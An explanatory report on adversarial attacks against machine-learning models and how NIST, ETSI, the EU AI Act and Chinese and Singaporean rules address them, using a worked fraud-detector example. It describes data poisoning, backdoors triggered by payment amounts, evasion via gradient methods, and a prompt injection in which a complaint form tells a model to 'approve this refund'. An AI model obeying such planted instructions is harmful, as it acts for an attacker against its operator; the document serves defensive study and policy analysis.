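# Adversarial attacks and training-data privacy in national cybersecurity frameworks for machine learning

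## Learned models, their attackers and the frameworks meant to protect them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on programs that learn from data, and of defences against them. An attacker can craft an input that the program misclassifies, plant false records in the data it learns from, or copy it by collecting enough of its answers. Those answers can also reveal whose records were in the training data. In the past few years, governments and standards bodies have begun covering these attacks in their cybersecurity frameworks, meaning the laws, standards, catalogues of safeguards and official guidance that set out how organisations should secure their systems.

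In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules, and a security flaw is usually a mistake in them that someone can find and patch. A learned model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure has fitted to data, so there may be no faulty line of code to correct. The introduction to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) justifies separate guidance by pointing to "distinct differences to software", including the corruption of training data, hidden instructions in text that a language model reads, and the way organisations manage data. How far conventional safeguards still apply is disputed and probably depends a good deal on the attack.

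### A fraud detector as a learned model

Suppose a payment processor wants to stop thieves from using stolen cards. It holds several million past payments and knows, for each one, whether the cardholder later reported fraud. To keep the arithmetic small, let the model look at only three things: the amount in hundreds of euros, whether the card is abroad (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the number of payments on the card in the past hour. It combines them into a score,

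z = −4 + 0.4 × amount + 1.5 × abroad + 0.8 × payments,

and converts the score into a probability of fraud, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A €900 payment abroad, the third in an hour, gives z = 3.5 and p ≈ 0.97. The processor blocks everything above 0.5.

Nobody chose the four numbers in that formula. They are the weights, and training produced them. The procedure starts from arbitrary values, takes one past payment, computes p and compares it with the truth, y, which is 1 for fraud and 0 for an honest payment. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that would have reduced the error:

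new weight = old weight − η × (p − y) × input.

Here η is a small constant, the learning rate, and the input for the first weight is always 1. Suppose the €900 payment turns out to be legitimate, made by a customer on holiday. With η = 0.01, the update lowers the weight on the amount from 0.40 to about 0.31 and the other weights by less. The same payment now scores 0.93. Training repeats this update over the whole collection, usually many times, until the errors stop shrinking.

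A real detector has hundreds of inputs, and a large language model has billions of weights, but the cycle of computing, comparing and adjusting is much the same. The language model's output is mostly compared with the next word in a passage of existing text. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, similarly defines training as a process to determine or improve a model's parameters (its word for weights) by using training data.

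After training, the processor typically freezes the weights and opens the model to queries. A merchant's software sends the details of a payment through an application programming interface (API) and gets back a probability or a yes or no. The merchant never sees the weights or the past payments, but a patient person can still recover a good deal of both, which causes many of the problems with learned models.

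### What an attacker wants, can reach and knows

Security engineers traditionally sort harms into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read information. Integrity means that nobody has tampered with data or with the way a system behaves, and availability means that the system works when its users need it. A leak of customers' payment histories, or of the model's weights, would breach the detector's confidentiality. If a stolen card scores 0.3 when it should score 0.9, integrity has failed, even if nobody broke into a server and the code ran as written. A flood of queries that stalls the checkout harms availability, as does bad training data that makes the model block everybody.

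Research on learned models uses nearly the same division. Vassilev, a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists an attacker's possible goals as availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Privacy replaces confidentiality because learning about the training data is a goal in its own right, and an attacker can pursue it without opening any files.

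An attacker's access matters as much as their goal. A thief at a shop terminal can submit payments one at a time and sees only whether each goes through. A merchant with an API account may see the probability to several decimals and can send thousands of invented payments overnight. Someone who supplies the processor with data can alter records without querying the model. Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the weights and can calculate which change to a payment lowers its score fastest. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's answers and has to search by trial and error. A defence that works against the thief may fail against the merchant, so a claim that a model is "secure" means little unless its author specifies the attacker.

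The main attacks occur at different stages of a model's life. The earliest is data poisoning, in which an attacker inserts or alters training data. For example, a fraud ring gets its own thefts recorded as honest payments, and the next round of training lowers the weights that would have caught them. The holiday payment above illustrates this with a high learning rate; a single false label among several million records would have little effect. During training, or in a ready-made model that the processor downloads and adapts, an attacker can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. A larger detector with a backdoor might approve every payment ending in 13 cents and otherwise perform normally.

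The remaining attacks target a model in use. In evasion, the thief changes the payment. A €300 payment abroad, the first in the hour, gives z = −0.5 and p ≈ 0.38, so the detector lets it through. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example, and for image classifiers the alteration can be too small for a person to notice. Prompt injection affects language models. For example, a fraudster writes "approve this refund" in a complaint form, and the model that reads the form for the processor follows the instruction. Model extraction means reconstructing a model's weights or behaviour from its answers, which would let a rival sell a copy of the detector or let a thief test payments on one. In membership inference, an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record, such as one customer's payment to a clinic, was in the training data.

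Names for these attacks differ between documents, which can mislead readers. The ETSI standard classes data poisoning as a type of "adversarial attack", a term that many researchers keep for crafted inputs. It also uses "model inversion" for any privacy attack that infers sensitive information about training data from a model's outputs. Read literally, that definition includes membership inference, yet a later provision on analysing threats lists the two as separate items.

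### Laws, standards, catalogues, profiles and guidance

The documents that deal with these attacks differ in legal force. A law binds everyone within its scope, and a regulator can penalise those who break it. A standard is a specification that a recognised body has agreed through a formal procedure, and nobody has to follow it unless a law, a contract or a customer requires it. A standard's wording can make it look stricter than it is. In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks what an organisation has to do only if it wants to claim conformity, and "should" marks a recommendation. Under the ETSI baseline, developers "shall" put a model through a security assessment before release and "should" use independent testers to do it.

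A control catalogue is a list of specific safeguards, or controls, from which an organisation picks those that suit its systems. The American one, NIST's Special Publication 800-53, has more than a thousand entries, counting optional enhancements, on matters such as access restriction, logging and staff training. An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting entries and adding instructions. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework instead lists outcomes that an organisation should achieve, without prescribing how, and a profile identifies which of those outcomes deserve priority in a given industry or for a given technology. Voluntary guidance, the loosest kind of document, is advice that organisations may follow or ignore.

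One kind of document can give legal effect to another. Federal information-security law and a mandatory NIST standard, FIPS 200, require US agencies to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems, except national security systems, and contracts then extend parts of it to suppliers. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has requested. Once the EU publishes the standard's reference in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law. The standard remains optional, but a company that doesn't follow it has to prove compliance some other way, which most would rather avoid.

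### The American documents

In the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September 2026, President Trump directed federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or earlier publications. The order defines SI to include what federal law already defines as AI, which is machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The two terms refer to the same technology for now, but their meanings may later differ because the order also asks the president's science adviser to propose a new statutory definition. Federal statutes, state laws and other countries' frameworks still use "AI".

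NIST publishes most of the relevant American documents, but it is a standards institute and cannot impose fines. Its most widely useful contribution is a classification of attacks, the NIST taxonomy, which first appeared in 2023. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of learning, the stage of a model's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Its six authors come from NIST, Northeastern University, the networking company Cisco and the American and British government institutes for AI safety and security. The document is not binding, and Vassilev and colleagues intend it to inform other standards and practice guides by giving them a common language. This edition is final, but NIST replaced the file with a corrected version in April 2025 and in June gave notice of a further error that it plans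 to fix in a later revision.

The other two NIST documents on AI security are unfinished. One is the Cyber AI Profile, which applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), by authors from NIST and the non-profit research organisation MITRE, came out as an initial preliminary draft on 16 December 2025. It has three focus areas: securing the components of AI systems, using AI in cyber defence, and thwarting AI-enabled cyberattacks. Only the first is about attacks on learned models, while the other two concern AI as a tool. A document with both "AI" and "cybersecurity" in its title may therefore not cover attacks on models.

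Comments on that draft closed on 30 January 2026. NIST held three online working sessions in April and May on the profile's elements, technical content and usability. Its project page, now headed *Cyber SI Profile*, still lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". Such a profile would remain voluntary for private companies.

The second unfinished project matters more to engineers because it covers the controls they install. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* began in the summer of 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. Its abbreviation changed from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026, but the project remained the same. NIST plans overlays for five situations: an organisation that adapts and uses a generative model such as a chatbot, one that uses and fine-tunes a predictive model, one that runs a single AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself),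 one that runs several agents together, and a developer that builds AI systems. The fraud detector belongs to the second group.

Work on that second group is the furthest along, but it is still at an early stage. NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and, on 8 January 2026, an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI, ahead of a workshop the following week. It asked for comments by 13 February to consider for the first public draft. As of early December 2026, the project page lists no such draft for this or any other use case. NIST calls the planned overlays "guidelines". Federal agencies, which are already buying and deploying AI systems, have to apply the underlying catalogue but have no finished AI overlay to apply with it.

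NIST published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework is voluntary and much broader, covering fairness, transparency and safety as well as security. The taxonomy is the better guide to the technical details of attacks.

### From a British code to a European standard

The ETSI baseline is further along than anything NIST has under way because it is a complete set of requirements and a formal standard. It began as a code of practice that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity. DSIT consulted on the draft in the summer of 2024, and many respondents wanted to know how to implement it. DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* records that the department therefore commissioned an implementation guide from John Sotiropoulos, a security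 architect at the software company Kainos who helps lead a well-known list of security risks for language-model applications.

DSIT published the finished code on 31 January 2025 as a voluntary document, having planned from the outset to hand it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI issued a technical specification based on it in April 2025. After a formal approval procedure that began in September, ETSI adopted the text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. Unlike the specification, the standard created obligations for national standards bodies, which had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

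The European text is visibly derived from the British code. The two introductions list the same differences between AI and traditional software in almost the same words, and a table in the European text still explains one of its categories by what developers are expected to do under "the voluntary Code". DSIT (2025) has promised to revise the British code and guide to mirror the ETSI versions. A company that has worked through either set of documents should find little new in the other.

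The baseline sets out thirteen principles in five phases, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data, and assigns most of its provisions to particular roles. Developers create or adapt a model, System Operators deploy and maintain it, and Data Custodians control the permissions and the integrity of the data. End-users and what the standard calls affected entities mainly receive information and protection. One organisation can hold several roles. If the payment processor builds the fraud detector and a bank runs it within its own systems, the processor is the Developer and the bank is the System Operator. A bank that builds its own detector holds both roles. The standard covers deep neural networks and generative AI, but not systems that academics build purely for research and will never deploy.

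Some provisions of the ETSI document are concrete, such as the requirement that developers release cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) so that recipients can verify the model components they receive. Others are less specific. Developers and operators "shall" make sure that their systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but the document doesn't state how strong an attack or how high a success rate would count as failure. It also warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls. Given that warning, it is hard to see how an assessor could hold a company to the requirement unless a companion document supplies a threshold. ETSI points to a separate specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating conformity.

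### The EU AI Act after the "digital omnibus"

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is the only general framework in this group that is binding law and imposes AI-specific security duties across many industries. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems or have them developed and place them on the EU market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. It also covers foreign companies that sell into the EU. Its obligations increase with risk. It bans a few practices, places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and places few or no duties on most others.

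High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can obtain a loan. Annex I covers AI that is a safety component of a product that other EU laws already regulate, or is itself such a product. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Annex III includes models that assess creditworthiness but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 applies to a bank's loan model but not to its fraud detector, even though the two may share most of their data and be open to the same attacks.

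Article 15 does not yet apply to anyone. Under the original timetable, the duties for Annex III systems would have begun on 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I systems a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), commonly called the digital omnibus, postponed both dates. It was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July. The new dates are as follows.

| Date | What applies |
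|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance, certifying bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement begins for rules that already apply |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans concerning AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before August 2026 |
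| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The European Union blames the delay partly on the late arrival of the standards that were to tell companies how to comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. The organisations missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August of that year. One harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in preparation. A company that follows the ETSI baseline may well be better protected, but it gains no presumption that it has met Article 15, because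 the baseline comes from a different organisation and lies outside the Commission's request.

Systems already on the market get further relief, because the high-risk rules will apply to them only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. Those used by public authorities must comply by 2030 regardless. This test is workable for ordinary software, but when an owner retrains a model every month on fresh data, it is less clear which retraining, if any, counts as a design change. A lender could therefore run a scoring model for years without knowing for certain whether Article 15 covers it.

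One cybersecurity duty in the Act already applies. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, with a longer transition for older models, and fines became possible a year later. The Commission has not asked for a harmonised standard here either. It refers companies to a code of practice, but the European Parliament notes that the code, however useful, cannot give the legal presumption that a harmonised standard would.

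The omnibus also adds to the AI Act a rule previously found only in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements, from routers to office software. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets those requirements is deemed to satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act as well, to the extent that the product's EU declaration of conformity covers them. This spares manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, but much may come to depend on whether a declaration drawn up for general product security deals with poisoned data and adversarial examples, or just with passwords and updates.

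### China and Singapore

China has regulated AI one kind of service at a time. Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022, and rules on "deep synthesis", meaning media that software generates or alters, followed in January 2023. In July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The measures took effect on 15 August 2023 and bind companies that offer text, image, audio or video generation to the public in mainland China. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic security requirements for the same services and took effect on 1 November 2025. The prefix "GB/T" marks it as recommended, so its formal status is close to that of a European standard. A fraud detector falls outside both the Interim Measures and the standard because it generates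 no content for the public.

Singapore has kept to voluntary guidance. Its Cyber Security Agency published the Guidelines on Securing AI Systems in October 2024, together with a companion guide of practical measures. Like the ETSI baseline, the guidelines cover a system from planning to the end of its life. They are meant for both predictive and generative models, so the payment processor could already use them for its detector.

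## How published attack research enters the frameworks

Most of the frameworks' material on attacks originated in academic papers, but the people who draft standards seldom cite those papers. They work from surveys that categorize the research, public catalogues of attack techniques and other official guidance. Writers select, rename and shorten the material at each step, so an engineer who reads only the final standard may get a different picture from the one in the research.

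### Sorting papers into categories

The NIST taxonomy follows the published papers most closely. Vassilev and colleagues drew on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research. They had to be selective, since more than 11,000 works on the subject appeared on the main preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and their 2025 reference list has 449 entries. They also left out attacks on the computers and networks that a model runs on, such as stealing the password to the payment processor's server, because they consider these a matter for ordinary cybersecurity.

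They first separate predictive models, which label or score things as the fraud detector does, from generative models, which produce text, images or other content. For predictive models, the main groups are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative models, the main groups are poisoning, direct prompting attacks (the user attacks the system by typing to it) and indirect prompt injection (the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads).

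Within each half, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by when they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goals are the three described earlier (availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise) and, for generative models, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on the model's use.

For predictive models, the taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, the source code or the inputs that the model receives in use, or may only be able to send queries. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can add training records but cannot choose their labels. For generative models, the taxonomy adds "resource control", meaning control over documents or web pages that the model processes while running. It also classifies attacks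 by what the attacker knows. Between white-box and black-box attacks, it adds a grey-box category, which covers, for example, cases where the attacker knows a model's design but not its weights.

Suppose a merchant uses their API account to find out whether a certain customer's payment to a clinic was in the detector's training data. The system is predictive and the attack takes place after deployment. The attacker's goal is privacy compromise, their capability is query access, and their knowledge is black-box. In the taxonomy, this attack is membership inference (NISTAML.033).

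A single identifier can cover papers with very different methods. Vassilev and colleagues trace membership inference back to work on genomic data, where researchers spoke of "tracing attacks". One later method compares the model's error on a record with a fixed threshold. Another first trains thousands of imitation models, which takes far more computation. Both methods have the same aim and the same identifier, so anyone estimating how likely the attack is has to read the text, and often the papers.

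The numbering is slightly inconsistent. The first two digits usually indicate the attacker's goal: 01 for availability, 02 for integrity, 03 for privacy and 04 for misuse. But 05 stands for supply-chain attacks, which are a route into a system and not a goal. Prompt injection is NISTAML.018, which looks like an availability attack, but the index also lists it under integrity, privacy and misuse. Model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the model itself, has three numbers. An organisation that files incidents under these identifiers should probably record the attacker's goal separately. It should also check for corrections because, according to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, the error NIST announced in June 2025 is on the page where the index begins.

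### Authors and editions

NIST's taxonomy took more than four years to reach a final version. One NIST author and four from MITRE wrote the first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). NIST never finalised that draft and replaced it in March 2023 with a new one by Vassilev and colleagues. The new draft became final in January 2024 but kept the label "2023 edition".

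Vassilev wrote that edition with Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and with Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson of Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco later bought. Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute joined them for the 2025 edition. The mix of government, university and industry authors probably makes the categories more acceptable to all three groups. It also means that companies that sell security products help decide what counts as a threat, though nothing in the scheme obviously favours one product.

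The main changes NIST names in the 2025 edition are a restructured section on generative AI and the index with its identifiers. The edition also has new sections on AI agents, benchmarks, and evasion and poisoning outside the laboratory. Some definitions also changed. In the 2023 glossary, prompt injection is a technique in which a "hacker" enters text to make a chatbot do something unauthorised. In the 2025 glossary, it is an attack that exploits the way applications join untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The newer definition is more useful to an engineer because it identifies what to redesign.

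When NIST released the edition in March 2025, it said it planned to update the taxonomy every year. As of December 2026, its publication page shows no later edition.

### The references in the ETSI baseline

ETSI's baseline lists 25 references, none of which is a research paper. All are "informative", which means a company can conform to the standard without reading any of them.

Eleven of the 25 entries come from government bodies, regulators or intergovernmental groups, including three from NIST. Five come from companies (Amazon, Cisco, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI), and the Nvidia entry links to software. Four are technical documents from ETSI itself or from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, and one is the EU's AI Act. The remaining four come from MITRE, the software-security group OWASP, the World Economic Forum (jointly with IBM) and ELSA, a European network of AI security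 researchers. ELSA is the closest to an academic source, but its entry links to the network's home page.

The NIST taxonomy is the best starting point for tracing the baseline back to the research. ETSI cites it under only one of the thirteen principles, the one on evaluating threats. A different principle covers the duty to withstand adversarial attacks, and its twelve references don't include the taxonomy.

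ETSI also cites the 2023 edition, although the 2025 edition had been out for more than eight months when ETSI adopted the standard. The reference most likely came from the British code, which dates from January 2025, when the 2023 edition was still current. The department that drafted the code also includes the UK AI Security Institute, which supplied one of the 2025 edition's new authors. Under ETSI's rules, only the cited version of a dated reference applies, so an engineer who follows this one finds no identifiers, no section on agents and the older definition of prompt injection.

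Other entries are also out of date. The list includes a 2022 draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework alongside the final 2023 version, and a beta version of OpenAI's safety framework. The link for the UK data protection regulator's guidance leads to a consultation draft from 2020. No dated entry is later than 2024.

### MITRE ATLAS and OWASP

ETSI relies most heavily on OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. OWASP's AI Exchange, an online collection of threats to AI systems and controls against them, appears under ten of the thirteen principles. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems, appears under five. Martinez del Rincon, Nowroozi and colleagues write in *Study of Research and Guidance on the Cyber Security of AI* that the catalogue's content comes from observed attacks and from realistic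 demonstrations by AI red teams, who play the attacker to find weaknesses.

The two catalogues arrange research in a form that security staff already use, and ATLAS also includes incidents that may never appear in an academic journal. Vassilev and colleagues take one of their few real cases of poisoning from ATLAS, in which someone submitted altered ransomware samples so that the VirusTotal malware-analysis service would misclassify that family of ransomware. ETSI links to ATLAS's mitigations page but not to its case studies.

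Neither reference has a date, so under ETSI's rules the latest version applies. The references to the two websites can therefore cover attacks added later, while the taxonomy stays fixed at the 2023 edition. The websites' content can also change without going through ETSI's approval procedure.

OWASP material reached the British documents through people as well as citations. John Sotiropoulos helps lead the OWASP top ten on language-model risks. According to his employer, Kainos (2025), officials from DSIT and the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed each version of his implementation guide for the British code. DSIT's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* also cites a separate OWASP top ten on machine learning.

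### The research behind the British code

Academic research reached the British code through reviews that DSIT paid for. In *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, DSIT says it built the code on guidelines that the National Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies published in November 2023, and also drew on commissioned research.

One commissioned study is a risk assessment by the accountancy firm Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) describes the two literature reviews behind it, one of academic work and one of government and industry reports, supplemented by interviews. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues at Queen's University Belfast conducted the largest review. They searched about 18,000 publications from 2013 to 2023 and analysed 415 documents, including 323 academic papers.

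The reviewers are rather critical of those papers. About 60% of the papers on attacks assume white-box access, and a quarter assume that the attacker can easily interfere with training. Most deal only with image recognition, where attacks are simple to generate. The reviewers found no defence that anyone had evaluated in ordinary use outside a laboratory. They found the official documents no better supported, since those rest mostly on literature reviews, expert panels and opinion, without experiments.

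*Cyber Security for AI Recommendations* (Garraghan, 2024) identified 45 distinct recommendations in 67 publications, 30 of them academic. Garraghan is a professor at Lancaster University and also runs Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He found that guidance from OWASP, MITRE, NIST, Google and the National Cyber Security Centre overlapped considerably and that these organisations cited one another in several instances. When ETSI lists all five under a single principle, as it does for evaluating threats, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

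Garraghan also looked for evidence from systems in use and found 23 reported incidents or demonstrations, of which fewer than 30% were real incidents. He concludes that the effectiveness of most technical defences in the frameworks is inferred from laboratory work. One example is distillation, which trains a second model to imitate the first in the hope that small changes to an input will affect it less. The idea dates from 2014, and a 2016 paper exposed weaknesses in it, yet Garraghan found that OWASP and Germany's federal cybersecurity office still recommended it.

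Even reviews can introduce mistakes. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues list the 2019 NIST draft as a published standard, although NIST had already replaced it, and they give the AI Risk Management Framework the newer taxonomy's document number. An analyst looking up either entry would find the wrong document.

DSIT has since invited a team at Lancaster University to review the field again. In the university's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*, lead author Edward Austin calls for more work on securing AI systems across their whole lifecycle, beyond the models.

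### Three terms with different meanings

The ETSI baseline and the NIST taxonomy use some of the same words for different things. The table paraphrases the definitions in the current version of each.

| Term | ETSI | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Manipulating a model with specially crafted inputs so that it makes errors or produces unintended outcomes | No glossary entry; the text uses the phrase for attacks during training or deployment, including privacy attacks |
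| Data poisoning | Introducing malicious data into training datasets to compromise the system's performance or behaviour | A poisoning attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data, by inserting or modifying records |
| Model inversion | Inferring sensitive information about the training data by analysing the model's outputs | No glossary entry; the text describes reconstructing a representative example of a class in the training data |

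The first difference affects what a company must do to meet ETSI's requirement to withstand adversarial attacks. ETSI's definition probably doesn't cover a rival who copies the fraud detector through its API, because the rival can send ordinary payments and receive correct answers. A reader who knows only the taxonomy would assume that it does. Other ETSI provisions deal with copying, but a company that tested only for "adversarial attacks" could overlook it. A reader who knows only the ETSI text might wrongly assume that a research paper's defence against "adversarial attacks" must cover poisoned data, because ETSI counts poisoning as an adversarial attack.

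ETSI's wording suggests that data poisoning means adding something harmful to a dataset, so a company that relies on it could look for the wrong evidence. A fraud ring can also poison a fraud detector by changing the labels on payments already in the dataset, which the taxonomy calls label flipping. The taxonomy has a separate term, model poisoning, for attacks on the weights or the training process, but ETSI doesn't define a term for these. A bank that downloads a detector may check whether its training data was clean but not whether somebody altered the model afterwards.

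"Model inversion" is probably the most troublesome of the three. Vassilev and colleagues use it for a technique that might produce a typical face for one person in a face-recognition model but cannot directly recover the training photographs. ETSI's broader definition includes membership inference and property inference (learning, for instance, what share of the training records concern a certain group), which the taxonomy lists separately. A supplier could test only for the narrow technique and truthfully report that its model had passed a model-inversion test, while a customer who had read only the ETSI baseline would take this as reassurance about private data in general. ETSI's definition is also too narrow in one respect, since it mentions only a model's outputs, and some attacks reconstruct training records from the weights.

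A contract or test report could avoid most of this confusion by giving the taxonomy's identifier next to the attack's name, but the edition that ETSI cites has no identifiers.

### Whether to cite the papers or the intermediaries

Standards writers have good reasons not to cite research papers directly. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues found that the vast majority of papers, if not all, contained no specific guidance, and that the accompanying code usually required expert knowledge. A small company could not be expected to read hundreds of papers and decide which attacks matter. Citing a fixed edition of a survey instead also lets a supplier and an auditor work from the same text, even if a new attack is published during the audit.

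Intermediaries can also help to build agreement. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 replies to its consultation. About 80% supported the proposed code and guide, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. This support matters because the code is voluntary and depends on companies' willingness to use it. But a safeguard that respondents support may still fail against a capable attacker.

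The delay is the easier problem to fix. ETSI could cite the taxonomy without a date, as it already does with OWASP and ATLAS. A new edition would disrupt very little because conformity doesn't depend on the references. Lost caveats are harder to fix because a requirement has to be short and research findings usually come with conditions.

ETSI's provision on APIs shows how a framework can omit the qualifications that researchers attach to a control. Developers who offer an API to outsiders "shall" apply controls against attacks through it. ETSI's example is a rate limit, which makes a model harder to reverse engineer. Garraghan found the same advice in OWASP, MITRE and elsewhere, but added that the right limit needs thought because some model designs take more queries to copy than others. Vassilev and colleagues warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around query limits, so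 organisations should use them with caution. The provision includes neither qualification, so an assessor could be satisfied with a rate limit even if a patient attacker could still copy the model in two weeks.

ETSI kept some caveats. In a provision on public training data, it says developers are likely to discover poisoning only after training, "if at all", so it requires them to record where the data came from. It says much less about the general state of defences. Vassilev told Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025) that attacks were more numerous and more powerful than the available defences. Someone who reads only a list of requirements could easily conclude that meeting them solves the problem.

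On balance, ETSI was right to use intermediaries, but it relied too much on the ones furthest from the evidence. Citing the taxonomy beside each requirement about a particular attack would have added perhaps a dozen lines to a sixteen-page document and led readers to the known limits of each defence.

In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation on how much risk a company should accept, because the answer depends on the application. This is reasonable for a survey that covers everything from spam filters to medical models. ETSI requires operators to choose controls in line with their own "corporate risk tolerance", taking cost into account. The fraud detector's operator therefore decides how many stolen cards may get through, although cardholders and shops bear some of the loss.

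## Inputs crafted to make a model fail

Evasion and prompt injection require only an input that the model will process. Computer scientists demonstrated evasion against spam filters in 2004 and against image-recognising neural networks in 2013, and they still have no general defence. The problem is more urgent now that companies let language models read emails from strangers and act on them, because the hostile input can then be an ordinary sentence.

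### The worst input within a small distance

Suppose a model correctly labels an input x as y, and an attacker may change x by no more than a small amount, ε. The adversarial example is the permitted input on which the model does worst:

x′ = the input that maximises L(f(x′), y), subject to distance(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here f(x′) is the model's output and L is the loss, a number that increases as the output gets further from the correct label. Researchers also use the term more loosely for any permitted input that the model labels wrongly. The maximum matters to a defender because if a yes-or-no model such as the fraud detector correctly labels the permitted input with the highest loss, it correctly labels all the others too.

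A larger fraud detector might use 1,000 features (numerical inputs) instead of three. As before, it blocks a payment if its score, the weighted total of the features, is above zero. Each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. A payment with a stolen card scores 0.8, which converts to a fraud probability of 0.69, so the detector blocks it. A thief who knows the weights lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all 1,000 changes lower it by 1, to −0.2. The fraud probability falls to 0.45 and the payment goes through. If the features range from 0 to 1, each has changed by only 1% of its range.

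An attacker can move a linear score by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes. In the three-feature detector, those sizes add up to 2.7, so the same attack moves the score by only 0.027. An attacker can move the score of a model with thousands of inputs much further, even if each weight is tiny.

If an ordinary error such as rounding instead shifted the same 1,000 features by 0.01 in random directions, most of the changes would cancel out. The score would typically move by 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, and flipping the decision would take a move 25 times as large. A test on a million past payments therefore measures how often the model errs on inputs that occur in normal use, but reveals very little about inputs that somebody has searched for.

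The result also depends on how the researcher measures distance. The example limits how much any single feature can change. Another common measure counts how many features the attacker changes, and under that measure the thief could take 0.9 off the score by changing just nine features by a full unit each. A defence against one kind of change may do nothing against the other.

### What the attacker can see

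Most models aren't linear, but they usually behave almost linearly over small changes to the input. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to a small change in each feature. The fast gradient sign method shifts every feature by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent repeats this in smaller steps and moves the input back within the limit whenever it goes outside. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to study them is to test systems against the worst case.

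A merchant with an API account can often attack the detector without its weights. If the detector returns a probability, the merchant can change some features slightly, see whether the probability falls, and estimate the gradient from many such queries. The thief at a shop terminal sees no probabilities, but can still start from a payment that the detector accepts and change it step by step towards the one they want, though this takes many attempts. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The merchant could send that many overnight, but a bank would probably block the thief's card after a handful.

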